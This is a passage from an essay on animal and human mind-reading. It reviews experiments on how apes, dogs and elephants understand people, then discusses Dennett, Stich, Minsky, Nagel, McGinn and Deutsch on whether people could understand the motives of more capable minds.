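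Alicia Melis and colleagues (2006) altered the booth so that the chimpanzees couldn't see the rival. To get the food, the chimpanzees had to reach through a tunnel, and they used an opaque tunnel more often than a clear one in which she could have seen the arm. In another version, both tunnels were clear, but the rival had her head between her knees and could only listen. One tunnel had a noisy door and the other a silent one. The chimpanzees had learned about the doors in a different setting, and they preferred the silent one from the first trials.

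Call and colleagues (2004) tested whether chimpanzees distinguish a person who won't give them food from one who can't. In both cases the person held food but didn't hand it over, and the experimenters made the movements as similar as they could. When the person was unwilling, the chimpanzees begged more intensely and left earlier. They got no food in either case, so the lack of it can't explain the difference.

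In two further studies, the person behaved identically in both conditions at the crucial moment, and only what he had done just beforehand differed. For example, a person handling a box of food might be playing with it or trying to open it, and the chimpanzees gave up on him sooner when he was playing.

One experiment came close to testing whether apes grasp a person's reason as well as the goal. David Buttelmann and colleagues (2007) showed six chimpanzees raised by humans how to operate a device that produced lights or sounds. The demonstrator always used an odd part of the body, such as a foot. The chimpanzees quite often copied him if his hands had been free, but mostly used their own hands if he had needed his to carry a heavy bucket. They seem to have registered his reason. However, they could see that reason, and Call and Tomasello think that only apes raised by humans are likely to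 copy actions so closely.

By 2008, Call and Tomasello had reversed their earlier view. They concluded that chimpanzees understand others through a "perception–goal psychology", in which a person acts because of what she sees and wants. They had found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

### Clever Hans and the behaviour-reading objection

Psychologists had an old reason to doubt claims that animals were clever. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to calculate, and a commission of experts found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see him. Without knowing it, questioners leaned forward slightly while they waited for the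 taps and straightened up a little at the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when they straightened.

People tell this story as a warning about careless experiments, and it led experimenters to take precautions like the empty room in which Sarah chose her photographs. But Hans was also remarkably good at reading people, responding to an expectation they did not know they were showing. He did this without needing to know what a sum was or what von Osten hoped to prove about horses.

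The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. Under *Morgan's canon*, one should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. The rule was a corrective to Romanes's analogies from his own mind. Morgan later added that it doesn't exclude the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

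Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, developed this suspicion into an objection to nearly all the ape experiments. A chimpanzee can conclude that a rival knows where some food is only from something observable, such as the rival's having been present and facing the food when someone hid it. The chimpanzee must therefore already have the category "was present and facing the food" and expect rivals in that category to go after the food. That expectation is enough to predict what the rival will do, so the chimpanzee doesn't also need to think that the rival *knows* where the food is.

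They illustrate this with one of Hare's experiments, in which chimpanzees competed for food. A low-ranking chimpanzee watches someone hide food while Joe, who outranks it, looks on. When the door opens, Joe has gone and Mary, another high-ranking chimpanzee, is there. If the low-ranking chimpanzee now becomes bolder, it may think that Mary doesn't know where the food is. But it may only have learned that animals that were present and facing the food when it was hidden tend to go for it, and that others tend not to. A further control would not help, because experimenters can only vary things that the chimpanzee can observe.

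Povinelli and Vonk think chimpanzees form general categories rather than learning a separate response to each sight and sound. One such category is *threat display*, which covers any animal with pursed lips and bristling hair and carries an expectation of being charged or hit. If Povinelli is right that only humans later evolved an ability to reason about mental states, people would attribute mental states to chimpanzees whether or not chimpanzees attributed them to anyone.

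Call and Tomasello reply that a behavioural rule can explain any single result, but that explaining all of them would take many separate rules, and that there is no evidence the animals learned these rules. They add that rules for predicting others don't explain imitation, in which chimpanzees do what a person was *trying* to do. They also argue that, by the same reasoning, we would have to deny that young children understand goals, since many of the tests came from research on infants.

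The point about imitation seems the best of these. Povinelli and Vonk would accept the comparison with infants, because they say that research on infants has a similar problem. The complaint about the number of rules is weaker against general categories than against separate habits. Still, their objection shows that behaviour reading could explain the results, but it isn't evidence that chimpanzees are behaviour readers.

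The two hypotheses make different predictions only when a familiar cue is not followed by what usually follows it, as when the imagined field researcher walked past her usual chimpanzees. An experiment could distinguish between them by giving an animal a cue whose meaning it could not have learned by watching others.

### Barriers that look alike

Heyes had proposed such an experiment in 1998. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that differ on the outside only in colour. It can see through one pair but not the other. Later it meets a person wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone wearing these goggles, so it can't generalise from their behaviour. If it treats a person in the transparent pair as able to see, it has apparently used its own experience to work out what someone else can see. Povinelli and Vonk recommended a version with a red and a blue bucket. They said that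 if a chimpanzee begged from the person wearing the see-through bucket, they would be convinced that it represented her as seeing.

Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks tried the idea with eighteen-month-old infants. Some wore a blindfold that looked opaque but was easy to see through at close range, and others wore an ordinary one. The first group was more likely to follow the "gaze" of a blindfolded adult to a toy. Katja Karg and colleagues adapted the test for chimpanzees. The chimpanzees ignored the difference between two face masks when they followed a person's gaze. But when they could steal food from under one of two lids, they preferred the one they knew was opaque from the person's side.

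The largest test was with pet dogs, which might be expected to do well because they live with people and are good at reading human cues. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, built a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel and put a transparent screen in one and an opaque screen in the other. The dogs looked through both, and later stood where they could see the tunnels but not the screens inside.

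In the first experiment, 32 dogs had to find a hidden experimenter who was making chopping sounds on a board. 23 went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen, evidently remembering which one they could see through. The experimenter then came into view and gazed down one tunnel towards a bucket at the far end. The dogs looked first where she was gazing on 60% of trials, more than chance, but it made no difference whether the screen in that tunnel let her see the bucket.

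In the second experiment, the experimenter forbade 60 other dogs to take either of two treats and hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. The dogs should have preferred the treat she couldn't see, behind the opaque screen, but they didn't. They did wait longer before stealing a treat when she was in the room than when they had watched her leave, so the prohibition had some effect.

This is good evidence that dogs do not readily use their own experience in this way, but much weaker evidence that they can't. Lonardo and colleagues point out that the dogs could eat both treats in either order and faced no consequences for taking the visible one. Karg's chimpanzees had done badly in one version of the task and well in another. A determined skeptic could say that the successful animals learn a general fact about the barrier, such as that it blocks lines of sight, and apply it to people, but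 it is hard to say how such an animal differs from one that understands what people can see.

### Beliefs that the ape knows to be false

Chimpanzees failed the early false-belief tests. In one of Hare's competitions, some dominant chimpanzees had not seen where the food was hidden, while others had seen it hidden but had not seen it moved to a new place. A low-ranking chimpanzee that understood false beliefs should expect a rival who missed the move to search the old place, and so should feel safe going to the new one. The low-ranking chimpanzees treated both kinds of rival alike. Chimpanzees also failed a different game run by Kaminski and colleagues, which six-year-old children passed.

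In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried a test that didn't require the apes to make a choice. They showed videos to dozens of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes, as The Scientist's *Apes Seem Capable of Inferring Others’ Thoughts* describes. To hold the apes' interest, they filmed a quarrel between a man and someone in an ape costume. The man saw the costumed figure hide in one of two haystacks, or hide a stolen object in one of two boxes, and then he left. While he was away, the figure left the scene or removed the object from it. When the man came back to search, the apes tended to look first at the place where he wrongly believed the figure or object to be. In the version with boxes, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either box did so.

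Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) gave apes a chance to help a person. The person put an object in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other. The person then tugged at the lid of the first box, now empty. If he had been out of the room during the move, he presumably wanted the object and was looking in the wrong place. If he had watched the move, he presumably wanted something else. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, taken together, opened the box with the object more often for the person who had missed the move. Few experiments address motives more directly, because the person tugs at the same lid in both cases but his goal depends on what he believes.

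Both results have alternative explanations. Heyes suggested that the apes in the eye-tracking study might have responded to movements and shapes on the screen rather than to what the man believed. In a control experiment, Krupenye and colleagues replaced the actors with moving shapes, and the apes no longer looked ahead in the same way. A man who has missed something is ignorant as well as mistaken, so an ape might help him because he lacks information, without attributing any particular false belief to him.

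In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the false-belief test with the barrier test. An actor in a video went behind a barrier while someone else moved an object. One group of apes had learned from a real barrier of this kind that it was opaque, and another group had learned that they could see through it up close. The first group looked more towards the place where the actor would search if he had missed the move than the second did. A rule about what people do after certain visible events can't easily explain this difference, because both groups saw the same video.

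It is reasonable to think that apes can keep track of some simple false beliefs, but the evidence for this is much less secure than the evidence that they understand goals and perception. The eye-tracking and helping tasks both come from research on human infants, and several teams that repeated the infant versions did not get the original results. Most of the support for the ape findings comes from new designs rather than exact repetitions, and several of the same researchers worked on the 2016 and 2019 studies.

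### Bonobos that point for someone who missed the hiding

An animal can show more of what it understands by trying to change what someone does. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports a test of three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each bonobo sat across a table from Luke Townrow and watched a second person put food under one of three cups. If Townrow found the food, the bonobo got it.

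In the first practice trials, the bonobo and Townrow both saw where the food went, and Townrow always turned over the right cup. In the test trials, a barrier stood between him and the cups while the other person hid the food. Each bonobo completed 24 knowledge trials, in which the barrier had a window, and 24 ignorance trials, in which it did not. In both conditions, after the barrier was gone, Townrow waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was, so that his behavior would not show whether he knew.

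The bonobos pointed more often and more quickly when the person across the table had not seen the food. The odds that they would point when he had seen it were 0.29 times the odds when he had not. Their points were usually accurate. In a separate experiment, the bonobo Nyota pointed much less when nobody was across the table, so he was not simply reaching for the food.

The sample was only three bonobos, and the psychologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. They were also unusual bonobos. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, a review, lists Kanzi and Nyota among the apes that had already pointed to inform people, and finds that most such apes grew up in human homes or had language training. These facts don't account for the difference between the two conditions, but they limit what can be said about bonobos in general.

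Tauzin objects that the task wasn't new to the bonobos, although Dennett's demand requires a new one. The practice trials taught them that food arrives without pointing if the person has watched the hiding. They may have applied this lesson to the knowledge trials, which were similar. In the ignorance trials, a bonobo that did not point got the food only about a third of the time, because Townrow had to guess among three cups. It might therefore have learned to point, or have fallen back on a habit from earlier dealings with people. In Tauzin's own experiments with larger samples, apes changed how they pointed when the situation required it, but only human infants did so to help an ignorant partner.

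Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test. This counts against the suggestion that they discovered in the ignorance trials that they did worse if they didn't point, but they could still have started the test with a rule such as "point if he didn't face the food when she hid it". Tauzin's objection then becomes a version of Povinelli and Vonk's, which the bonobo experiment was not designed to answer.

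Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise a different difficulty. Suppose a witch has chained you up in a dungeon and left the key outside the window. A stranger walks by. You don't know what he knows, but you would still bang on the window and point at the key. The bonobos may have been in the same position. They may have expected Townrow to find the food when he had seen it, but had no expectation when he hadn't, and pointed just in case. To show that they understood his ignorance, an experimenter would have to show that it led them to expect something specific. For example, they might expect him to look for information, or be surprised if he picked the right place out of fifty on his first try.

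In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) accept that their experiment can't rule this out, but they think it more likely that the bonobos expected him to fail, because this fits the other evidence that apes keep track of beliefs. They do not address Tauzin's objection. Michael Tomasello, who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that chimpanzees can also recognise ignorance. In 2012, Crockford and colleagues found that wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when others in the group did not know about it. However, a snake is alarming in itself, a complication that the bonobo test removed.

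### When chimpanzees follow a pointing hand

People can also point things out to apes, and the ape then has to work out that the person is trying to help. In these tests, a person who knows which of two boxes contains food points at it. Human infants understand this by about fourteen months. For decades, chimpanzees mostly chose at random, and many researchers concluded that they could not conceive of someone wanting to inform them. Chimpanzees did better in tests involving rivals, which seemed to support this conclusion.

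Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, suspected that the chimpanzees had not been paying attention to the person. They tested nine chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. One of two boxes, placed a metre and a half apart, held tools that the chimpanzee needed to get grapes with a person's help. The chimpanzee could use a key to open only one box per trial.

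Each chimpanzee had twelve trials in each of three conditions. In one, the person called its name, grunted as chimpanzees do over food, looked at the right box and pointed to it. In another, she only looked and pointed, and in the last, she only looked and grunted. She squatted midway between the boxes and pointed with her arm across her body, so that her hand would not simply draw attention to the nearer box.

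| What the person did | Trials with the right box |
|---|---|
| Called the name, grunted, looked and pointed | 73% |
| Looked and pointed in silence | 53% |
| Looked and grunted | 46% |

Only the first figure was reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. One chimpanzee, Medina, was right on all twelve trials with the full set of signals and on seven with silent pointing. Another, Indi, was right on eleven in both conditions. By the stricter statistical test, three of the nine were individually above chance in the first condition. The study can't separate the effect of the name from that of the grunts, but Melis and colleagues think the combination probably mattered, since earlier experiments that involved calling an animal's name had not always worked.

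Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees understand cooperative intentions once someone has their attention. Their results support the claim about attention better than the claim about intentions, because a chimpanzee that was looking at the person might follow the direction of her arm without considering why she had raised it. To show that chimpanzees understand the intention, an experiment would have to make the same arm movement helpful in one condition and not in another. Still, the results weaken an inference that researchers had made for decades, that poor scores showed chimpanzees lacked the concept being tested. At least some of those scores seem to have come from animals that were thinking about the food.

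### Elephants and human voices

Wild animals also have to judge people, and their mistakes are more dangerous. Karen McComb and colleagues (2014) studied elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, where Maasai herders sometimes spear elephants but Kamba farmers seldom threaten them. They recorded Maasai and Kamba men saying in their own languages that a group of elephants was coming, then played the recordings to 47 elephant families from a hidden loudspeaker.

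The elephants were more likely to bunch together and smell the air when they heard Maasai men than when they heard Kamba men. They were also less alarmed by Maasai women and boys, who rarely hunt, so language alone can't explain their reactions. They also took account of age and sex, which help predict who might carry a spear.

The elephants' ability to classify people by the danger they pose is impressive and very useful, but it is a form of behaviour reading and does not require any idea of what a particular man wants. A Maasai man who had come to count elephants for the park would sound just as dangerous as one who had come to avenge a dead cow, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the elephants could tell them apart.

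### Goals that animals could not have themselves

The evidence on this point is better for apes than for elephants, because experimenters have varied the motive and kept much else the same. There is strong evidence that apes respond to a person's attention, what she can see or hear, whether she is willing to give them something, and what she is trying to reach or open, and weaker evidence that they take account of her beliefs. But an ape could have the same goals as the people in these experiments. The actor in the cage wanted bananas or to get out, and the rival in the booth wanted the food.

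The experimenters also had another motive throughout. Townrow wanted to find out whether bonobos represent ignorance, so he used a barrier with a window, waited ten seconds, and asked where the food was even when he had seen it. A bonobo could read his attention perfectly and point at the right moments without knowing why he kept looking for grapes under cups. None of these studies tested whether the animals understood the experimenters' motives, or whether they would understand the imagined field researcher's interest in grooming and fights.

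Such a test would be hard to design. The barrier test works because an experimenter can give the animal the relevant experience first and then see whether it applies that experience to a person. But an experimenter can't give a chimpanzee the experience of wanting to publish a paper. An experimenter could instead change something that matters only to the distant goal and see what the animal expects. Suppose a keeper weighs each chimpanzee every morning to work out its dose of medicine, and one day the scales break. A chimpanzee tested as Sarah was could choose between a photograph of the keeper fetching other scales and one of the keeper handing out fruit. A chimpanzee that chose the scales might only have learned that the keeper always has scales with her, while one that chose the fruit might not understand medicine or might be hungry.

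## 1981 to 1986: thought experiments about minds more capable than ours

In the experiments with apes, the ape always had to work out what a more capable human was doing. In the 1980s nobody could put people in the ape's position, so several writers imagined it.

### Dennett's Martians

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described several ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one works out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what its design is for. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though someone who pumped it full of liquid helium would have to go back to physics. When even the design is out of reach, one can adopt the *intentional stance*:

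1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

An interpreter assumes that the subject believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A woman at a party could work out the ratio of guests wearing spectacles to guests wearing trousers, but she doesn't come to know it because it doesn't interest her. The interpreter also attributes basic desires for survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, along with desires for whatever the subject thinks will help it get these. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. This method resembles Davidson's principle of charity, but it also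 works on subjects that don't speak. For example, an interpreter can predict that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed.

Speech affects how specific a motive can be. Dennett doubts that anyone could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that hadn't asked for them. But words can also make a desire look more exact than it was. If a waiter asked a customer how many baked beans he wanted, the customer would have to name a number he had never cared about.

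Dennett's central claim is that something really does have beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. He excludes a lectern because the method does not help predict what it will do. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everyone already knew that it would stay put.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected with a story about Martians who find people as simple as an engineer finds a thermostat. They know enough physics to calculate the path of every particle. They see particles where people see brokers, buildings and bids, yet they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead without supposing that anyone wants or believes anything. If people have beliefs only because the intentional stance is useful for predicting them, then people apparently have no beliefs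 from the Martians' point of view, because the Martians have no use for that stance. Whether someone has a belief would then depend on how clever the observer is.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had dialled with the other hand or if someone else had placed the order. Martians who don't see that all these movements would amount to the same order have overlooked a pattern in the world. Dennett compares them to someone who has studied one spark plug in detail without realising that many different devices would do the same job in the engine.

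He then has a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict the same event. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and both hear her side of the call. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including how the car will avoid a collision by slowing down at an intersection five miles away. The Earthling knew nothing about the intersection, so her success looks like magic to the Martian. He can't see how she knew that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car.

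She knew because she understood what the caller was trying to do. Like the imagined chimpanzee in the forest, the Martian lacks that knowledge, but his predictions would not fail in new situations, because physics applies to those too. If a mind like his is possible, a machine could predict everything people do without working out why they do it.

But the Martian probably wouldn't stay ignorant for long. A physicist this good could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand, or if the caller had found the wine shop closed. After enough of these calculations, he would notice that very different movements lead to the same purchase or the same dinner, which would give him good reason to group them together. "He wants to buy the shares" would then be a convenient label for a pattern the Martian had already found.

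Dennett noticed another flaw in the story. The Martian competes with the Earthling, so he already treats her as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. To get around this, Dennett suggested that she might have learned Martian and disguised herself as a Martian. But he argued that beings who observe, predict and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves. He concluded that the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, though they might fail to apply them to people. A member of his audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also have calculated in advance what the Earthling would say. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a creature with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

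To the charge that belief is relative to the observer, Dennett replies that although people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, its success doesn't depend on their choice. He concedes that if a man deceives himself about his marriage, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes, and that in principle two schemes of interpretation might fit the same person equally well. But he thinks such rival schemes hardly matter in practice, and borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense, and a human life provides a very long message.

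### Stich on errors and puppets

Dennett's method starts from how a rational agent would behave, but people are often irrational. *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s that Stich later reprinted (Stich, 2011), gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. If she took him to be perfectly rational, she would have to conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is trying to cheat her. Most people would assume that he isn't very good at sums yet. Desires can be irrational too. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar at the checkout anyway. An interpreter who could attribute to Smith only the desires he ought to have couldn't say that he wanted the chocolate.

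Dennett replies that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as the evidence requires. Stich prefers this to a strict insistence on rationality, but he thinks the ideal adds nothing to the explanation. He argues that people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves. They easily understand the boy's mistake because they have made similar ones. When someone's mistakes are nothing like their own, they begin to doubt whether he has beliefs at all, which is why Stich thinks exotic minds and the insane "fall outside the reach of intentional explanation." Stich's view is close to Grandy's principle of humanity and has the same weakness with unfamiliar minds.

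Dennett had suggested that people could take the intentional stance towards creatures on another planet if natural selection had shaped them. Stich takes the argument to be that selection favours true beliefs and therefore rational minds. He rejects it because selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and these may be false. For example, an animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat all similar food as poison, even if most of it is safe.

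Stich is more convincing about how people ordinarily understand one another than about how well they could do it if they tried. A zoologist who had never made the animal's mistake could discover it by experiment and then predict that the animal would refuse safe food. Stich himself describes a similar version of Dennett's method, in which investigators observe a species to find out which failings of memory and reasoning best predict its behavior. That would take much longer than guessing what one would do oneself, but it doesn't require the two minds to be alike.

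His other objection draws on Dennett's remark about a different kind of Martian. Dennett had admitted that it would upset our view of people as believers if some of them turned out to be organic puppets that Martians operated by remote control. But the intentional stance would predict the puppets' behavior as well as anyone else's. If the discovery would still make us doubt that they had beliefs, then having beliefs must involve more than being predictable in this way, and what happens inside the head must matter too. The same is true of motives, since an interpreter might correctly predict that a puppet will stop to buy wine for dinner when only the Martian controlling it has a reason to buy the wine.

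### Minsky's case for aliens who think like us

Dennett's Martians at least have goals and know that they do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the same would be true of almost any intelligent species. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people and aliens could converse if the aliens wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways.

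Minsky called one of his two arguments *economics*. Every creature that solves problems has limited space, time and materials, and Minsky thinks the efficient way for it to represent its situation is to divide the world into objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion possible combinations of features. A mind that did not group some of them into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Objects simplify how a mind represents space, and goals similarly help it manage time by letting it decide what to do and what to think about. Minsky also expects aliens to break hard problems into smaller ones. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built their theory of a "General Problem Solver" on this idea in the late 1950s. Minsky knew of no other method with comparable power, though he saw no way to prove that every intelligence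 must use it.

The other argument, *sparseness*, is meant to show that aliens would arrive at some ideas identical to ours. Minsky thinks that for certain useful ideas, anything that does the same job is either the same idea or vastly more complicated. A process that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will therefore keep finding the same few, and he believes evolution is such a process.

Minsky's evidence came from an attempt to explore all possible computers. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols by following a finite set of rules, and one can list such machines in order, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly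 making a string of symbols one symbol longer. A machine that counted in a different way would need a much larger set of rules, so a search would find many ordinary counting machines first.

Minsky found the same rigidity when he tried to alter arithmetic by hand. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything works again, we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 is zero and 4 plus 5 is 3, so we can't use these numbers to keep track of sheep. Aliens who count at all should therefore count as people do.

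Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak", and they are weakest on goals. Arithmetic is the only idea he examines in detail, and he suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way. Even his result about arithmetic depends on starting with the smallest sets of rules, whereas evolution starts from whatever animals already exist. He also accepts that sparseness must fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways, and motives are often complicated.

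Even if Minsky is right that every intelligent species has the idea of a goal, an interpreter would still not know which goals a particular species had. Shared ideas about objects and numbers would help people and aliens begin a conversation, in which the aliens could explain what they wanted. Minsky's condition about cooperation is therefore important, because his argument is much less help in working out the motives of a species that does not want to explain them.

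Minsky imagines a critic who asks about aliens so far beyond us that we could not understand their concerns, and he answers that communication with them may be impossible. His arguments may apply only to beings that still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. He hopes that even aliens more advanced than these would keep track of the space and time they used, and that people could recognise this. But people would still not know what the space and time were for. AI researchers later made a related argument, that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

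### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel defended his belief that some facts are beyond human comprehension. Williams explained in a 1986 review, *A Passion for the Beyond*, that the book is about how a person can combine her own perspective with an objective view of the world that includes her. One chapter replies to Davidson's argument that we cannot make sense of a wholly untranslatable scheme of thought.

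Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that Nagel is arguing against the view that everything that exists must be something people could conceive of. The view allows for learning. A woman who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but she could learn to, so snow is not a counterexample. The view rules out only things that minds dramatically superior to ours could conceive of but ours never could.

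As Nagel understands his opponents, they argue that it makes no sense to talk about things people could never conceive of. To do so, people would have to use general ideas they already have, such as existence. His opponents claim that these ideas apply only to things that people's more specific ideas can also describe. On this view, if we can truly say that a thing exists, concepts within our grasp must be enough to describe everything else about it.

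Nagel replies with an example:

1. Some people have a mental age that stays at nine for life. There are truths, in mathematics for instance, that other adults understand and these people never could.
2. There might be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those of the permanent nine-year-olds.
3. Those beings might understand truths that we never could.
4. So there may be things that people could never conceive of, even though the general idea of existence applies to them.

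If everyone had a mental age of nine, one of them could correctly say that there is something about mathematics he will never understand, even though he lacks the concepts to describe it. A philosopher among them who declared that every truth was within their reach would be mistaken, and the opponents' claim is wrong for the same reason.

Edward thinks that Nagel has explained only why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our reach. Davidson knew that his view was unnatural and argued for it from Tarski's account of truth, an argument Nagel never discusses. Edward compares Nagel's approach to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive. This is a fair complaint about how Nagel argued. But Nagel's example is worth more than an intuition because it describes a kind of mind that exists, and Davidson's appeal to Tarski was weak anyway.

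Edward's example improves on Nagel's. A child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Suppose tests show that the child will never be able to follow such an explanation unless the position is fairly simple. The child understands what kings, moves and checkmate are, so the failure isn't due to a missing concept.

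So people might have all the concepts needed to state a truth and still be unable to understand it. Edward uses this to defend Davidson, who claimed only that anything true in another language can be stated in ours. Davidson could accept that a superior being's theory might translate into English sentences no human could ever follow. Edward's case adds a second way for an interpreter to fail. Unlike the imagined chimpanzee, which lacked the concepts for the researcher's goal, Edward's child has every idea it needs but can't hold enough of them in mind at once.

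### McGinn and Deutsch on the reach of human minds

Nagel had argued that some truths might be beyond people, and McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), claimed to have found one. He says that a type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, and a person may grasp things that a monkey can't, such as the idea of an electron. Human minds also evolved, and McGinn sees no reason why evolution should have equipped them to understand everything. Something beyond our understanding need not be remarkable in itself, just as ultraviolet light is no stranger than visible light, although human eyes can't see it.

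McGinn's example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but thinks people can never discover what it is. Introspection presents experiences without showing how they depend on the brain, and he thinks that studying the brain won't reveal the connection either. People can feel the problem but not solve it, and he suggests that they may be like five-year-olds trying to understand the theory of relativity. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, puts his thesis as a choice: either people aren't smart enough for the problem, or they are "smart in the wrong way". In the second case, a mind might be very capable in general and still be unable to understand one particular thing.

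*The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991) is a scathing response to McGinn. Dennett accepts that some things may be beyond human understanding for ever, but says McGinn has drawn the boundary without considering the tools people use to extend it. Without pencil and paper, or chalk and a blackboard, no human brain could manage long division, let alone calculus. The most powerful of these tools is language. Dennett also rejects the example of the monkey and the electron, because the monkey can't understand the question and so "isn't baffled, not even a little bit", whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. He challenges McGinn to produce a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

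Edward's child is such a creature. It asks why the player resigned and understands its own question, but it never manages to follow the answer, even with a board and pieces to help. The example shows that someone might understand a question without being able to understand its answer. But Dennett wanted a real example, and this one is imaginary, so it doesn't show that people are ever in that position.

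McGinn may also have confused two kinds of closure. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that he needs the strong kind, a limit on what a mind can represent, and that merely psychological closure does not establish it. Dennett's review gives the example of quantum physics, which the physicist Richard Feynman liked to say nobody understands, although physicists can state the theory and calculate with it. If a theory of consciousness turned out to be like that, people might possess the right theory and still find it baffling.

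The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people can explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an essay on a web forum, quotes Deutsch's answer. If the brain's limits are a matter of speed and memory, people can overcome them with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. On the kinds of calculation a brain can do, Deutsch relies on the result that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He thinks that brains are universal in this sense.

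One reader who commented on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* said that in kindergarten he could already have learned to manipulate symbols, and so could have carried out any calculation one step at a time. But he wouldn't have known why he was doing it, and couldn't have worked out a step he had forgotten. This is a serious problem for Deutsch's argument. A person with a pencil and enough time could follow the rules that a superior alien's brain follows and never learn what the alien was thinking about. A universal computer runs the programs that people give it, but someone who wants to understand a new theory has to find the right ideas herself, and being able to calculate doesn't guarantee that she will.

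Deutsch's better evidence is the history of science, in which people have come to understand much that once seemed out of reach. McGinn himself mentions that John Locke thought the nature of matter would always be a mystery, and Locke seems to have been wrong. But past success can't show that there is no limit, just as the child's success with simple positions can't show that the child will manage the hard ones.

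Deutsch also thinks that an AI that could create explanations would be a universal explainer too, no different in kind from a person. People who faced a more capable machine would then be like the farmer from 1700, who could learn, though if McGinn is right they might be more like the chimpanzee. Even if Deutsch is right, learning might take decades, and an interpreter often needs to know a subject's motive the same day.

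### From theories to motives

McGinn and Deutsch were arguing about theories, but understanding a motive takes much less than understanding a theory. Edward's child can't follow the four moves, but once it has heard that the player was bound to lose, it knows why he resigned. A nine-year-old whose mother sits up late over a gap in a proof may know that she is trying to repair a mistake and wants to finish before a rival does, without knowing what the proof is about. People might understand a far more capable species in the same way, as long as they could recognise the general kind of reason it had, such as finding something out or correcting an error. They would find it harder if they had no general idea of what the species was doing, as the chimpanzee had none of what the researcher's notes were for.

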